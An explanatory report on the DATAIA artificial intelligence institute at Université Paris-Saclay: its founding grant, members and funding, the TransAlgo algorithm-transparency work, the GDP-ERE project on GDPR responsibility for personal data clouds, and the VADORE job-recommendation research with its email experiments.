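# Institut DATAIA Paris-Saclay: research on the societal, legal and economic effects of AI

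## How DATAIA brought lawyers, economists and computer scientists together

DATAIA (now also written DataIA) is the artificial intelligence institute of Université Paris-Saclay, a research university south-west of Paris. It started in 2017 and uses grants, seminars and courses to link researchers from the area's universities, engineering schools and national research bodies. By mid-2025 it had more than 800 permanent researchers in 47 laboratories, according to a presentation by the institute's deputy director for research (Wassermann, 2025, *The Institute of Artificial Intelligence at Paris-Saclay University*). Most of its work is in mathematics, computing and their uses in science and medicine. A smaller part, which involves lawyers, economists and sociologists, is on how AI affects law, work and society.

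### The founding grant

In 2016 the ANR, the French national research funding agency, opened two calls for Convergence Institutes, a few large centres that would each bring several disciplines together around one problem of scientific and public importance. According to *Instituts Convergences*, the agency's review of the scheme's first years, each centre had to gather different kinds of researcher in one place to produce new knowledge jointly, offer master's and doctoral teaching tied to that research, and build a lasting organisation with a hiring strategy and simple management. The agency received 46 different proposals over the two calls and picked ten, which got €10.3 million each on average.

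Paris-Saclay's proposal was called I2-Drive, for Interdisciplinary Institute for Data Research. Its leader was Nozha Boujemaa, a computer scientist at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, who specialised in searching large collections of images. The proposal failed in the first round but returned in the second, when an international jury examined 26 projects, as ANR (2017) announced in March of that year. The jury gave five projects its top grade, and all five received funding. ANR's *Appel à projets « Instituts Convergences »* lists I2-Drive fourth in the jury's ranking. I2-Drive, soon renamed DATAIA, received €9.86 million and officially began work on 1 June 2017.

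Only two of the ten winners were limited to two fields. Q-Life, a Paris institute, combined the digital and mathematical sciences with the life sciences, while I2-Drive combined them with the social sciences. Most of the others studied biological, medical or environmental subjects and used computing as a tool. So the lawyers and economists were, at least formally, part of what the ANR was funding.

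Spending started slowly. By the end of 2018, nineteen months in, ANR had paid DATAIA €1.41 million, and the institute had spent €304,470, about 3% of the grant. Several of the ten centres were also slow to spend, which ANR attributed to two causes. First, each centre needed a consortium agreement signed by every partner before some of the money could be transferred, and DATAIA had 18 partners, more than any other centre except an urban studies institute in Lyon. Second, hiring doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers from outside the partner institutions took longer than planned. The contracts provided for a go/no-go review some years later, by which time the centres were supposed to have caught up.

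### Who took part, and on what themes

According to DATAIA's April 2018 press note, *Les experts de l'intelligence artificielle*, the institute had fourteen founding members, which had committed more than 130 researchers to the launch. Five were national research bodies: Inria, the CNRS (which covers all the sciences), the CEA (atomic and alternative energies), INRA (agriculture) and IFP-EN (petroleum and new energies). Four were universities: Paris-Saclay, Paris-Sud, Évry and UVSQ, the university of Versailles. École polytechnique, CentraleSupélec and the Institut Mines-Télécom taught engineers. The last two were ENSAE, a school of statistics and economics, and HEC Paris, a business school.

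DATAIA timed the note to follow a report on national AI strategy that the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani had handed President Macron a week earlier. The note profiled 31 people whom journalists could interview. Three taught law, one was a sociologist, one an econometrician and one a management scholar who worked on the ethics of technology. Nearly all the rest were mathematicians, computer scientists or engineers.

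The list is lopsided for an institute whose founding grant was based equally on both sides, but the lawyers had more influence than their share of the list. Two of them, Alexandra Bensamoun of Paris-Sud and Célia Zolynski of UVSQ, sat on the bureau, the small group that ran the institute with Boujemaa. Bensamoun wrote on liability and ethics in AI and had co-directed the legal part of a 2017 report to the prime minister. Zolynski worked on digital law and fundamental freedoms, and advised the French data protection authority on future developments.

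Two of the institute's initial research themes matched the interests of lawyers, economists and computer scientists. One was transparency, or how far outsiders can find out what an automated system does and why. The other combined data protection, regulation and the economics of data.

Much of the second theme's material came from European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations may collect and use personal data since May 2018. In *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination* (2024), Denis, the head of the French data protection authority, says it has become a worldwide standard. The regulation gives people rights over their data, including a right to recover it and take it elsewhere. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

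The European Union adopted the AI Act later, in 2024. It places duties on those who make or use AI systems according to the risk of the use. France was still settling part of the Act's enforcement in July 2026, when the ACPR, its banking and insurance supervisor, assumed in the briefing *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026) that Parliament would put it in charge of uses specific to finance.

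DATAIA issued a call for projects every year. Teams had to combine at least two disciplines, and the money went mainly towards paying doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The 2018 call produced five projects, three of them from Inria's Saclay centre, according to *3 projets du Centre Inria Paris-Saclay retenus par DATAIA*, an announcement by DANTE, the law laboratory of UVSQ. One was GDP-ERE, in which DANTE and Inria's computer scientists studied who is responsible when people keep their own data. DATAIA also supported VADORE, on job recommendations for the unemployed, and Bad Nudge Bad Robot, on machines that steer people's choices. By 2025, Wassermann had counted 25 projects with several partners since 2018, across all subjects.

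### TransAlgo and the limits of published code

Boujemaa was also concerned with transparency. While directing DATAIA, she led TransAlgo, a separate platform at Inria for research on the transparency and accountability of algorithms.

TransAlgo followed from France's Law for a Digital Republic, which took effect from October 2016. The law extended citizens' right to information to algorithmic processing, as Open Government Partnership's *Improving transparency of public algorithms and source codes* describes. A person subject to an administrative decision could now ask about the algorithm behind it. ENA's *Éthique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2020), a report from the school that trained France's senior civil servants, judged the French rules particularly ambitious on transparency, but added that administrations still had to work out the ethics for themselves.

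Publishing the source code is an obvious way to honour such a right, but it reveals more about older software than about machine learning. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the CNRS, explains why in *Algorithms to keep other algorithms in line!*, an article in the research magazine of the telephone company Orange. In expert systems, the older kind of AI, developers wrote the rules, and anyone competent could check them. A machine learning system derives its behaviour from data, so the published program may show how it learns but not what it has learned. Devillers mentions software that recognises an animal in a photograph but fails when the same animal appears in a different setting. The cause is in the training pictures, so someone could read every line of the program without finding it.

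Releasing the data and the trained model as well would help, but only up to a point. *Transparence des algorithmes d'apprentissage machine*, a French scholarly article, argues that machine-learning systems are hard to understand even for the experts who design them, because they optimise in ways that depart from human reasoning and are hard to explain in human terms.

A system's purpose can also be unclear to its users. Boujemaa gave the example of a satnav, in which a driver cannot tell whether the suggested route is the fastest one or one that passes places of commercial interest. An auditor could test this from the satnav's behaviour, without reading its code, by requesting thousands of routes, comparing each with the fastest alternative and checking whether the detours lead past particular shops.

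TransAlgo's ultimate aim was to develop algorithms that could audit other algorithms, and to promote systems that were, in Boujemaa's phrase, "accountable-by-design", meaning that they complied with legal and ethical rules from the first drafts. Inria proposed five working groups, and the platform would collect their tools. One group would study search rankings and recommendations, another bias and explanation in machine learning, and a third data protection and people's control over how others use their data.

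The results are much harder to establish. In its article, Orange promised that the new safeguards would "soon be available", but it named no finished tool and no system that TransAlgo had audited. Inria continued to work on the subject with its own later project, Regalia, which develops ways to audit large digital platforms from outside, known as black-box auditing. Rottembourg, who works on Regalia, connects the need for such methods to the two European laws on digital services and digital markets that the European Parliament passed in July 2022.

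Public algorithms still have the transparency problem that prompted TransAlgo, which has since ended. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale in its 2025–26 session, Odap, an observatory of public algorithms, reported that transparency was still patchy in the systems French administrations use. Odap used "transparency" to mean more than access to code and data.

### HEC Paris and the split of 2021

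HEC Paris was the founding member best placed to add business and economics to this work, but its documented part in DATAIA is small. The 2018 press note lists one person from the school, David Restrepo-Amariles, an assistant professor of law who directed the SMART Law research programme. He combined legal theory with empirical work to study how digital technology changes law and regulation, especially in finance, dispute settlement and international trade. The subject suited DATAIA well, but the note describes his existing work at HEC and mentions no project with the other founders. Wassermann's 2025 presentation mentions no project with HEC either. Individual HEC researchers may well have published with Paris-Saclay colleagues outside DATAIA.

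When DATAIA began, Université Paris-Saclay was a loose association of universities and schools. In November 2019 a single university of the same name replaced it, while École polytechnique, ENSAE and several other engineering schools formed a separate group, Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris). Institutions from both groups had been managing DATAIA, but by 2021 it had gone to the university. "We have repositioned DATAIA Paris-Saclay as the Université Paris-Saclay AI Institute," its new director, the Inria researcher Bertrand Thirion, told Université Paris-Saclay (2021). He added that the institute would keep working with IP Paris and HEC, whose projects complemented its own.

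By then HEC and IP Paris had their own centre, Hi! PARIS. Soon after its launch, ActuIA, a French news site about AI, reported that it brought together some 300 researchers from the two institutions to study AI and its effects on business and society. It planned to recruit 30 professors and 150 doctoral students. Companies funded it, with L'Oréal, Capgemini, Total, Kering and Rexel as founding patrons, whereas DATAIA had begun with a state grant. One of its two scientific directors was Éric Moulines, a statistician at École polytechnique whom DATAIA had listed among its own experts three years earlier.

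The split affected DATAIA's social side more than its technical side, which still had plenty of people. Of the six lawyers and social scientists in the 2018 note, one worked at HEC and two, the sociologist and the econometrician, worked at CREST, a research centre that ENSAE and École polytechnique share. All three were now on the Hi! PARIS side of the split. They could still work with Paris-Saclay, but DATAIA was no longer their schools' common institute.

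By this time the campus was receiving public money for AI through several channels, so it is easy to credit DATAIA with work that others funded. The ANR spent €22 million on 40 research and teaching chairs in AI across France, and ten went to Paris-Saclay. One of these was HUMAAINE, in which Devillers studies the ethics of machines that respond to emotions. Judging by the descriptions in the university's article, six of the others were at least partly about the brain or health.

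The same article presents AIDA, a partnership with IBM to automate companies' operations with AI, as the best example of DATAIA's appeal. The state contributed €12 million and IBM and its industrial partners €21 million, together more than three times DATAIA's founding grant. Near the end, the article says sociologists could help understand the consequences of AI inside companies, through collaborations that were then only taking shape.

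### What the DataIA-Cluster pays for

In May 2024 the French government named DATAIA one of nine "AI clusters" under France 2030, the national investment plan. The resulting DataIA-Cluster brings together 14 universities, schools and research organisations with a continuing education company, a mathematics foundation and the Gustave Roussy cancer centre. A minister opened it in April 2025, and its stated aims include tackling economic and societal challenges, "particularly in ethics, ecology and sovereignty" (Université Paris-Saclay, 2025). Frédéric Pascal, an applied mathematician who had belonged to the original bureau with Bensamoun and Zolynski, has directed the institute since 2023.

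Law and ethics have a place in the cluster's plan, though not a prominent one. Wassermann's presentation sets out three main axes: mathematics and AI, physics and AI, and AI for health. Several cross-functional areas run across them, and "data protection and ethics in AI" is one. The money follows the axes:

| Type of grant | Amount | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Modular chair | about €500,000 each | must fit the three axes |
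| Research project | about €100,000 each | priority to the three axes, open to AI in general |
| Working group | €10,000 each | priority to the three axes, open to AI in general |

Projects and working groups share €1 million, enough for about ten projects if no working group received anything. A lawyer or an economist could apply for this funding. To win a modular chair, they would presumably need to propose work within one of the axes, for instance on medical data. The call for those chairs ran from July to October 2025, according to *Grand dossier : l'IA*, UVSQ's running list of its AI activities.

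The cluster also has three "synergy chairs", which it assigned to teams and topics in advance. The first is on pre-trained models that need less data, the second is on generative AI and the large models behind it, and the third, ATLAS, is on AI for teaching and learning at scale. None of them is about law or economics, though ATLAS comes closest to a social question because it concerns what happens in classrooms.

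Companies that join DATAIA's industrial programme have shown similar preferences. In Wassermann's list of what the partnerships have produced, the doctoral and postdoctoral posts are in medicine, biology and the statistics of machine learning. The only item on regulation is an in-house training course.

The institute's annual calls for doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships are also open to the humanities and social sciences, which are named in its definition of data science "in the broadest sense".

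Legal research on AI has meanwhile continued at the member universities under other names. DANTE, the law laboratory that took part in GDP-ERE, runs LARTI, a project on the history and present challenges of law and AI, and presented it in February 2025 during the international AI summit in Paris. One of its two directors, Mélanie Clément-Fontaine, also helped lead GDP-ERE. UVSQ describes LARTI as DANTE's project, without mentioning DATAIA.

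### Courses and public debate

The institute addresses societal questions more in its teaching and public events than in its recent research grants. Teaching has its own budget. SaclAI-School, the campus-wide training programme, won €11.4 million from France 2030 for 2022 to 2027, more than DATAIA's entire founding grant.

BrevetAI, an online introduction to AI, came out of that programme. Staff at ENS Paris-Saclay, one of the university's schools, developed it, and DATAIA oversees it. Students and employees of the university could take it from September 2025, and on 15 September 2026 it opened to everyone on FUN MOOC, the French platform for free online courses. It has a discovery track of about 10 hours and an advanced one of about 20. DATAIA's *Le BrevetAI s'ouvre au grand public sur FUN MOOC !* (2026) says that learners need no technical background to understand the principles of AI or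 its legal, ethical and environmental problems. They work at their own pace through short texts, interviews with experts, practical exercises and tests.

For its next public event, DATAIA is organising a Civic AI Forum with the public broadcaster France Télévisions, the science museum body Universcience and the Paris Peace Forum. The forum is timed to take place shortly before the 2027 French presidential election. Citizens will discuss AI and democracy in workshops at the Cité des sciences in Paris on 12 and 13 March, and researchers, journalists and officials will meet for a conference at the Palais de la découverte on 1 April. DATAIA's *Civic AI Forum 2027* lists the subjects as the reliability of information, the use of AI in government and public participation, and who controls the technology.

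## Who is responsible when people hold their own data: the GDP-ERE project

A personal cloud is a store, at home or in a company's data centre, where someone gathers their own data and decides who may compute on it. It might hold bank statements, medical records and electricity readings that separate companies would otherwise hold. If the data leaks, it is not obvious whether the person, the company that supplied the store or the service that analysed the data is legally responsible. GDP-ERE, one of the projects DATAIA chose in 2018, was about this question.

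GDP-ERE's full title was *RGPD et Cloud Personnel : de l'Empowerment à la REsponsabilité*, or "GDPR and the personal cloud: from empowerment to responsibility". The computer scientists were Nicolas Anciaux, Philippe Pucheral and Guillaume Scerri of Inria's Saclay centre, the last two also at UVSQ. The lawyers were Mélanie Clément-Fontaine, who directed UVSQ's law laboratory DANTE, and Célia Zolynski. The aims DANTE gave the project were to work out how the design of a personal cloud affects each party's responsibility under the GDPR, and to propose changes to the law and the technology so that the parties could share it. Sébastien Chaudat began a law doctorate on the subject under the two lawyers, according to DANTE's *Lancement du projet GDP-ERE*.

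Most of the team already knew each other. Anciaux, Pucheral and Zolynski were working on PerSoCloud, an ANR project with Orange and the French start-up Cozy Cloud to design a more private personal cloud. In UVSQ's *Projet PerSoCloud "Personal and Social Trusted Cloud", 3 questions à Célia Zolynski* (2017), they said they hoped to influence French and European legislators and the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

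### Portability and the GDPR's roles

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to data portability. They can obtain the data they provided to an organisation in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format, and can have the organisation send it directly to another one where technically feasible. In *Le droit à la portabilité*, Netter counts this right among the few real innovations in a regulation that otherwise changed little except the penalties.

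The right covers only data that the person provided, and only when the organisation processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. A bank has to hand over a customer's transactions, but not the credit score it worked out from them. Article 20 does not apply to a tax office, which collects data under a legal duty.

The project's lawyers and computer scientists jointly wrote its main publication, *Empowerment and Big Personal Data* (Anciaux, Zolynski and colleagues, 2021), which distinguishes two uses of data portability. Some people only want to change supplier without losing their history, much as they would keep a phone number. Others move the data into their own store and use it themselves, and this second use raises the legal difficulty.

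The GDPR assigns duties by role. The data subject is the person the data describes. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and has most of the duties. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll company does for an employer. A third party is someone outside this arrangement, such as an insurer who receives a copy.

Someone who runs a personal cloud is the data subject, but also decides why and how to process the data, which is normally the controller's role. The GDPR does not apply to what a person does in a purely personal or household activity, and analysing one's own bank records at home would normally qualify. The regulation still applies to a company that provides the means for such activity.

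That company's role is harder to settle. It counts as a controller only if it decides the essential points, such as which data to process, how long to keep it and who may see it. In a personal cloud the user decides much of this, so a provider could present itself as only a toolmaker and its customers as the controllers. Anciaux and colleagues expect some providers to try this, but they think it would be wrong to impose every GDPR duty on a company that only supplies the means to compute.

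The exemption may also stop applying once the user sends results to a company or pools data with strangers. In 2018 the European Court of Justice held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page shared responsibility with Facebook for the page's visitors' data. In 2019 it reached a similar conclusion about an online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site. Like the owner of a personal cloud, both were using somebody else's tool. But neither was a private person managing their own records, so the rulings don't settle whether such a person would share responsibility.

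### Three places to keep the data

The design of the store affects all of this because it determines who can read the data. In *Personal data management systems*, Anciaux, Bonnet and colleagues surveyed existing designs and asked whom the user has to trust in each.

In a hosted personal cloud, a company such as Cozy Cloud logs in to the user's bank, energy supplier and other accounts on their behalf and copies the data into one place. The user chooses what to collect and which applications may read it. They have to trust the company, its employees and those applications, and one successful attack could expose many customers' data. Some hosts store only encrypted files and leave the key with the user. The host then cannot read or analyse the data, so the service offers little beyond secure storage.

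The second option is to keep the data at home, in software on the user's computer or in a small box plugged into the router. OpenPDS, a system of this kind, returns answers to precise queries from outside services instead of handing over the records. There is no central store to attack, but the user has to keep the device secure. In late 2016 attackers spread malware through similar devices, including badly protected printers, cameras and home routers.

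Secure hardware is meant to reduce that burden. One version puts a small database inside a tamper-resistant chip like those in bank cards. This design is very safe but can answer only simple queries. Inria, UVSQ and the company Hippocad were developing a medical version for 10,000 patients in Yvelines, the area around Versailles.

A more flexible version uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area inside an ordinary processor. Even a virus that controls the rest of the computer cannot read or alter what runs there. The processor can also prove to an outsider which program is running there, a process called attestation.

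### An electricity bill, hosted and at home

The joint article uses an electricity bill as its example. A smart meter records consumption in enough detail to show when people are at home and which appliances they use. Normally the supplier collects these readings and calculates the bill. With a personal cloud, the customer exports the readings to her own store. The supplier's billing program runs there and sends only the total back to the supplier.

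Each side then needs a guarantee from the other. The customer wants to know that the program will not send out her readings. The supplier wants to know that she has not deleted a cold week in January or altered the program. Applying the article's legal analysis to two of the designs gives roughly this:

| | Hosted store | Box at home, without secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The customer chooses the program; the host runs the system | The customer chooses the program and runs the system |
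| Who could leak the readings | The host, its staff, an attacker or the program, possibly for many customers at once | The program, malware or the customer's own mistake, usually for one household |
| Who would answer under the GDPR | Probably the host for the store; the supplier for the total it receives | The supplier for the total; the customer is probably exempt and the box's maker may be too remote |

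Storing the readings on a box in the customer's home protects them better against a mass attack, but if malware copies them from the box, she may have nobody to hold responsible. The supplier never had the readings, and the maker of the box may never have had access to them.

A TEE would help with the supplier's worry, since it can attest that the agreed program ran unaltered. But it cannot verify on its own that the readings are genuine. The meter would have to sign them digitally so that the program could check the signature.

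A malicious program might also hide information in its answers, such as in the last digits of each total. Anciaux has continued to work on leaks from programs that run in a personal cloud. In *Enabling secure data-driven applications* (2024), Carpentier, Sandu Popa and Anciaux set an upper limit on how much data can leak and tested their method on real datasets.

### Computing over thousands of personal clouds

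Medical and social research needs data from many people. In *Trustworthy Distributed Computations on Personal Data Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019), Ladjel, Anciaux and colleagues proposed a way to use such data without collecting everyone's records in one place.

A research laboratory, for example, first writes a manifest that states the purpose, the program, the data each person would contribute and the number of participants. In the paper's example, the laboratory wants to use data from 10,000 people to calculate the average quantity of anti-anxiety drugs prescribed to employees of each company. A regulator certifies the manifest, the laboratory publishes it, and people decide whether to join. Once enough have consented, the system assigns tasks to their devices at random. Most devices contribute their owner's data, and some combine data from others.

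Nobody supervises the whole computation. Before a device exchanges data with another, it requests an attestation that the other runs the standard monitoring program and follows the same manifest. If the check fails, the device stops and the computation produces no result. Every device checks the ones it exchanges data with, so the checks cover the whole computation. The data is encrypted in transit, and only the laboratory can read the final answer.

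The weak point is the hardware, because an owner who physically tampers with their own TEE may be able to read the data passing through it, though not to change the program. The other devices cannot detect this. Ladjel and colleagues propose spreading the work across more devices. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 owners have tampered with their devices. If ten devices do the combining, each handles about 1,000 records, and there is a 9.5% chance that at least one is compromised. If 100 devices do it, each handles about 100 records. To get 1,000 records, the attackers would then need to control ten of those devices, and the chance of that is about one in 20 million.

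The method almost entirely removes the risk of a large leak, but it does not make small leaks rarer. By the same formula, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 100 combining devices is compromised. The average number of exposed records is about 100 in either arrangement.

The evidence that it works at scale is partly theoretical. The team took measurements on eight computers, with up to 100 simulated participants and artificial data, and used a mathematical model to estimate the rest. Large computations took tens of minutes, which is acceptable for a study that might take weeks by hand. The design also assumes that participants own suitable processors. The tests used SGX, which Intel has since dropped from new consumer processors but kept for servers. *A Manifest-Based Framework for Organizing the Management of Personal Data* (Ladjel, Anciaux and colleagues, 2019) described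 a real case study then under way with 10,000 patients.

### What GDP-ERE itself produced

Only part of this work belongs to GDP-ERE. The last footnote of the joint article credits both GDP-ERE and PerSoCloud. The survey credits PerSoCloud and an Inria laboratory called OwnCare, and the paper on trustworthy computations credits PerSoCloud alone. Riad Ladjel's doctoral thesis, *Secure Distributed Computations for the Personal Cloud* (2020), covers the same subject as that paper. The team had already published *Secure and Distributed Computations for a Personal Cloud* (2018) on it, so the computing research was under way by the time DATAIA chose the project.

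The joint article adds a legal role for the manifest, which would be a contract between the participants as well as a description of the computation. The CNIL or the French cybersecurity agency would first approve the manifest, and each person would then sign it to give the consent that the GDPR requires. The authors imagine parents who want to reduce the time their children spend on video games. The parents could pool data on playing habits and test whether, for example, limiting the number of games works better than limiting the hours.

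DANTE had promised proposals for legislation. The article makes a "preliminary proposal" covering the manifest, its approval and a possible code of conduct for the sector, but it contains no draft amendment to the GDPR. It is unclear whether any regulator or legislator took up the idea.

The authors acknowledge the main objection to personal clouds, that they move work and blame onto individuals. They call this a "boomerang effect" because people who get their data back also get the job of protecting it. Anciaux and Pucheral had made the point before GDP-ERE began, writing with Tran-Van of Cozy Cloud in *SWYSWYK* (2017) that few people could properly take on the security role. Janssen, Cobbe and Singh, who were outside the project, questioned in *Personal information management systems* (2020) how far such systems solve the problems of data processing.

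GDP-ERE proposed graduated responsibility, in which each party would answer for the data in proportion to its part in the system and its use of the data. A person who only clicks "accept" on a hosted service would carry much less responsibility than one who administers a server at home. The principle is sensible and would stop a host from shifting everything onto its customers, but the article gives no scale for dividing responsibility. For example, it does not settle whether the maker owes anything to the electricity customer with malware on her box. The article also leaves out people who would rather not manage their data, and it acknowledges that self-hosting appeals mainly to those with the interest and skill for it.

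Uncertainty about liability may also have held the market back. Banque des Territoires' *Données personnelles* (2021) gave four reasons for the slow growth of such services in France: an unfinished legal framework on responsibility, and a lack of attractive uses, viable business models and secure ways to transfer the data.

### The law since the article

European law has since made data easier to obtain and put some limits on the companies that handle it. The Data Governance Act, which the joint article discussed as a proposal, has applied since September 2023. It requires companies that act as go-betweens for people's data to notify a national authority and bars them from using that data for their own purposes. A hosted personal cloud that arranges access for other companies could fall under these rules.

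The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers connected products such as cars and smart thermostats. It goes further than Article 20 of the GDPR. Users can obtain the data that their use of a product generates, in real time where relevant and technically feasible, and can tell the company holding it to share it with a service of their choice. These rights apply whatever the company's legal basis for collecting the data. The Act does not cover bank records, and it does not change the GDPR's definitions of controller and processor.

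The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *Fiche réglementaire RGPD* (2025), a leaflet from the French hosting company Cloud Temple, the changes could clarify some definitions, reduce the duties of small organisations and make data easier to use for AI and research. The package was still awaiting adoption in December 2025.

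Regulators have begun to explain how existing rules apply to secure hardware. Sweden's data protection authority published a report on TEEs and the GDPR in 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes the technology, welcomed it as practical guidance for people designing such systems in regulated industries like health care and finance.

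## Recommending jobs to the unemployed: the VADORE project

VADORE, which DATAIA supported, is software that recommends vacancies to unemployed people using data that the French public employment service already holds on them. Computer scientists and economists have worked on it since 2018 with the service, formerly Pôle emploi and now France Travail. The name is short for *Valorisation de données de recherche d'emploi*, roughly "making use of job-search data".

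According to Vadore's *Job Recommender Systems* (2023), the computer scientists, including Philippe Caillou, Michèle Sebag and Guillaume Bied, were then at LISN, a Paris-Saclay laboratory. The economists Bruno Crépon, Christophe Gaillac and Elia Pérennes came from CREST, which became part of IP Paris in the split, but the collaboration continued.

DATAIA paid for part of the research. *Toward Job Recommendation for All*, a 2023 conference paper by Bied, Nathan and colleagues, says that a DATAIA grant funded Bied, the lead author. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) credits the institute's founding ANR grant. Neither acknowledgement gives an amount. Vadore's *Using Data to Improve Job Search* names two other funders, Dares and J-PAL. Dares, the labour ministry's statistics and research department, is paying for the large trial described below. J-PAL is a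 research network that runs randomised trials of social policies.

### Learning from past hires

France Travail's existing system compares what a job seeker asks for with what each vacancy offers. For their experiments, the researchers built a simplified version that scores each vacancy by a weighted average of ten criteria. Occupation and skills count for about a third each, distance for 10% and the lowest acceptable wage for nearly 7%. A nearby job in the right trade therefore scores highly even if dozens of better-qualified people are likely to apply.

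VADORE's software learns from records of who got which job. During training, it takes a person who found work, the vacancy they filled and another vacancy that was open at the time. Neural networks turn the person and each vacancy into long lists of numbers, and a formula scores how well the person's list fits each vacancy's. If the filled vacancy doesn't score higher than the other by a set margin, the training procedure adjusts the networks. After many thousands of these comparisons, the software can score vacancies for people who weren't in the training records. It has separate components for location, for skills and for everything else, including the text of the advertisement.

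The employer offering the other vacancy in each comparison would not necessarily have turned the person down, since most people never applied for it. The score therefore partly reflects which jobs people apply for, as well as whom employers choose.

The two systems recommend very different jobs. The team compared them on 18,873 vacancies in transport and logistics from late 2019. On average, the vacancy that VADORE ranked first for a person came 2,027th on the stated criteria, and the best match on the criteria came 4,403rd in VADORE's ranking. The median estimated chance that an application would succeed was 6% for VADORE's first choice and 2% for the best match on the criteria.

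### Accuracy, speed and gender gaps in 2023

The team tested the system, called MUSE in the 2023 paper, on records from one French region between 2019 and 2022. The records covered 1.2 million job seekers, 2.2 million advertisements and 242,000 hires. Using weeks of data kept out of training, the team measured how often the job a person got was among the system's top ten recommendations.

The full system did this for 30.1% of the people hired, compared with 26.8% for XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that the team set up along the lines of the winning entry in a 2017 competition. MUSE was also about 70 times faster, taking 0.02 seconds per person instead of 1.4, because a quick first stage cut the list to 1,000 vacancies before a slower stage ranked them. For a million people, that is under six hours instead of 16 days. These results predate the project's use of large language models,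 which the paper left for later work.

A system that learns from past hires can also learn past discrimination. Bied and colleagues compared the jobs it recommended to women and to men with similar experience, qualifications and search criteria. They then measured the same gaps in actual hires:

| Gap between women and comparable men | In recommendations | In actual hires |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 0.6% lower | 0.5% lower |
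| Permanent contract | 3.3 points less often | 3.1 points less often |
| Full-time job | 6.6 points less often | 10.1 points less often |

On these measures, the software largely reproduced the gaps in the labour market but narrowed the gap in full-time work. The comparison leaves out about a third of job seekers, because their profiles were so typical of one sex that the team could not find enough similar people of the other. It also treats the hours and wage a person asks for as given, so a mother who asks for part-time work because she has no childcare counts as someone who prefers part-time work.

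The team has since tested ways to reduce the gaps, and plans randomised experiments on them.

### Weighing a job against the chance of getting it

The 2026 paper examines what a recommender should aim for. It treats a vacancy as a lottery ticket, with a probability *p* that an application succeeds and a payoff *U* to the applicant if it does. The payoff reflects pay, hours, distance and anything else the applicant cares about.

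Applying takes effort, and rejection hurts. A person should therefore demand a higher payoff from a long shot than from a safe bet. The lowest payoff worth applying for, here called *M*, is

M = B + C/p

where *B* depends mainly on how well off the person would be if they kept searching, and *C* combines the costs of applying and of rejection. The value of showing someone a vacancy, which the paper calls its expected surplus, is then

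Γ = p × σ × log(1 + e^((U − M)/σ))

The part after *p* is the average gain from being able to apply, assuming the application would succeed. It is close to zero when *U* is far below *M*, because the person will ignore the vacancy, and close to *U − M* when *U* is far above *M*. *σ* measures how much people's tastes vary in ways the system cannot observe. The best recommendations are the vacancies with the highest Γ.

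Take an invented job seeker for whom *B* is 2, *C* is 0.2 and *σ* is 1, with payoffs on an arbitrary scale:

| Vacancy | p | U | M | Chance of applying | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum guide | 5% | 7 | 6 | 73% | 0.07 |
| School caretaker | 20% | 4 | 3 | 73% | 0.26 |
| Warehouse packer | 50% | 1 | 2.4 | 20% | 0.11 |

Ranking by payoff puts the museum job first, although it is the least valuable one to recommend. Ranking by the chance of success puts the warehouse first, but this person would probably not apply and would gain little from the job. Ranking by the chance of applying puts the museum and the school level, although an application to the school is four times as likely to succeed.

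When people rarely apply, Γ is almost equal to the chance that a recommendation ends in a hire, which is *p* multiplied by the chance of applying. In the experiments, people applied to fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw, so the difference was negligible. In practice, the theory therefore supports a simpler rule, which is to predict the probabilities of both steps, the application and the hire, and multiply them.

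The model relies on the strong assumptions that job seekers know their own chances, do not become choosier when the recommendations improve, and do not compete with one another. The last assumption matters a good deal once a public service sends recommendations to everyone.

### Two experiments by email

The team tested these ideas in two experiments on job seekers in Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, the region around Lyon. In each, job seekers received a single email with a link to ten vacancies, and a random draw decided which algorithm chose the vacancies. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in behaviour beyond chance comes from the algorithm. Neither experiment had a group that received no recommendations.

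In March 2022 the researchers invited 102,314 people, and 18,947 took part. They compared five algorithms: the criteria-based system, the first version of VADORE, and three mixtures of the two. People clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies the criteria-based system recommended and applied to 0.45%. The most successful mixture kept the half of the candidate vacancies with the best hiring prospects, then ranked them by the person's criteria. It raised the click rate by 0.64 percentage points, or about 15%, and the average rating by 0.24 on a ten-point scale.

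Bied and colleagues take this as evidence that people want jobs they both like and can get. The mixture clearly beat the criteria-based system, but its lead over VADORE alone was only 0.18 points on clicks, which could easily be due to chance. Effects on applications were weaker, and the team observed only three hires.

The second experiment, in June 2023, had 150,000 invitations and 30,973 participants. It included a new version, VADORE.2, which also uses how well a vacancy meets each of the person's criteria and how likely they are to apply to predict hires. Another new algorithm predicted applications alone. Both had roughly twice the application rate of the criteria-based system, with gains of 0.29 percentage points for VADORE.2 and 0.38 for the other algorithm. Hires were again too rare for a useful comparison, though there was weak evidence that one mixture produced more of them.

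The researchers therefore used the model to compare the algorithms. They estimated from the second experiment the chance that a person would apply to each recommended vacancy and the chance that the application would succeed, then calculated Γ from these. They also identified the ten vacancies with the highest Γ for each person. The last column below shows each algorithm's average Γ as a fraction of the average for those ten vacancies.

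| Algorithm | Chance of applying | Chance of hire after applying | Γ as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | 0.25% | 0.43% | 24% |
| XGBoost, predicting hires | 0.49% | 1.14% | 61% |
| First VADORE | 0.44% | 1.38% | 63% |
| VADORE.2 mixed with criteria | 0.55% | 1.54% | 73% |
| Predicted applications | 0.68% | 1.36% | 83% |
| VADORE.2 | 0.60% | 1.87% | 91% |
| Optimum under the model | 0.66% | 1.94% | 100% |

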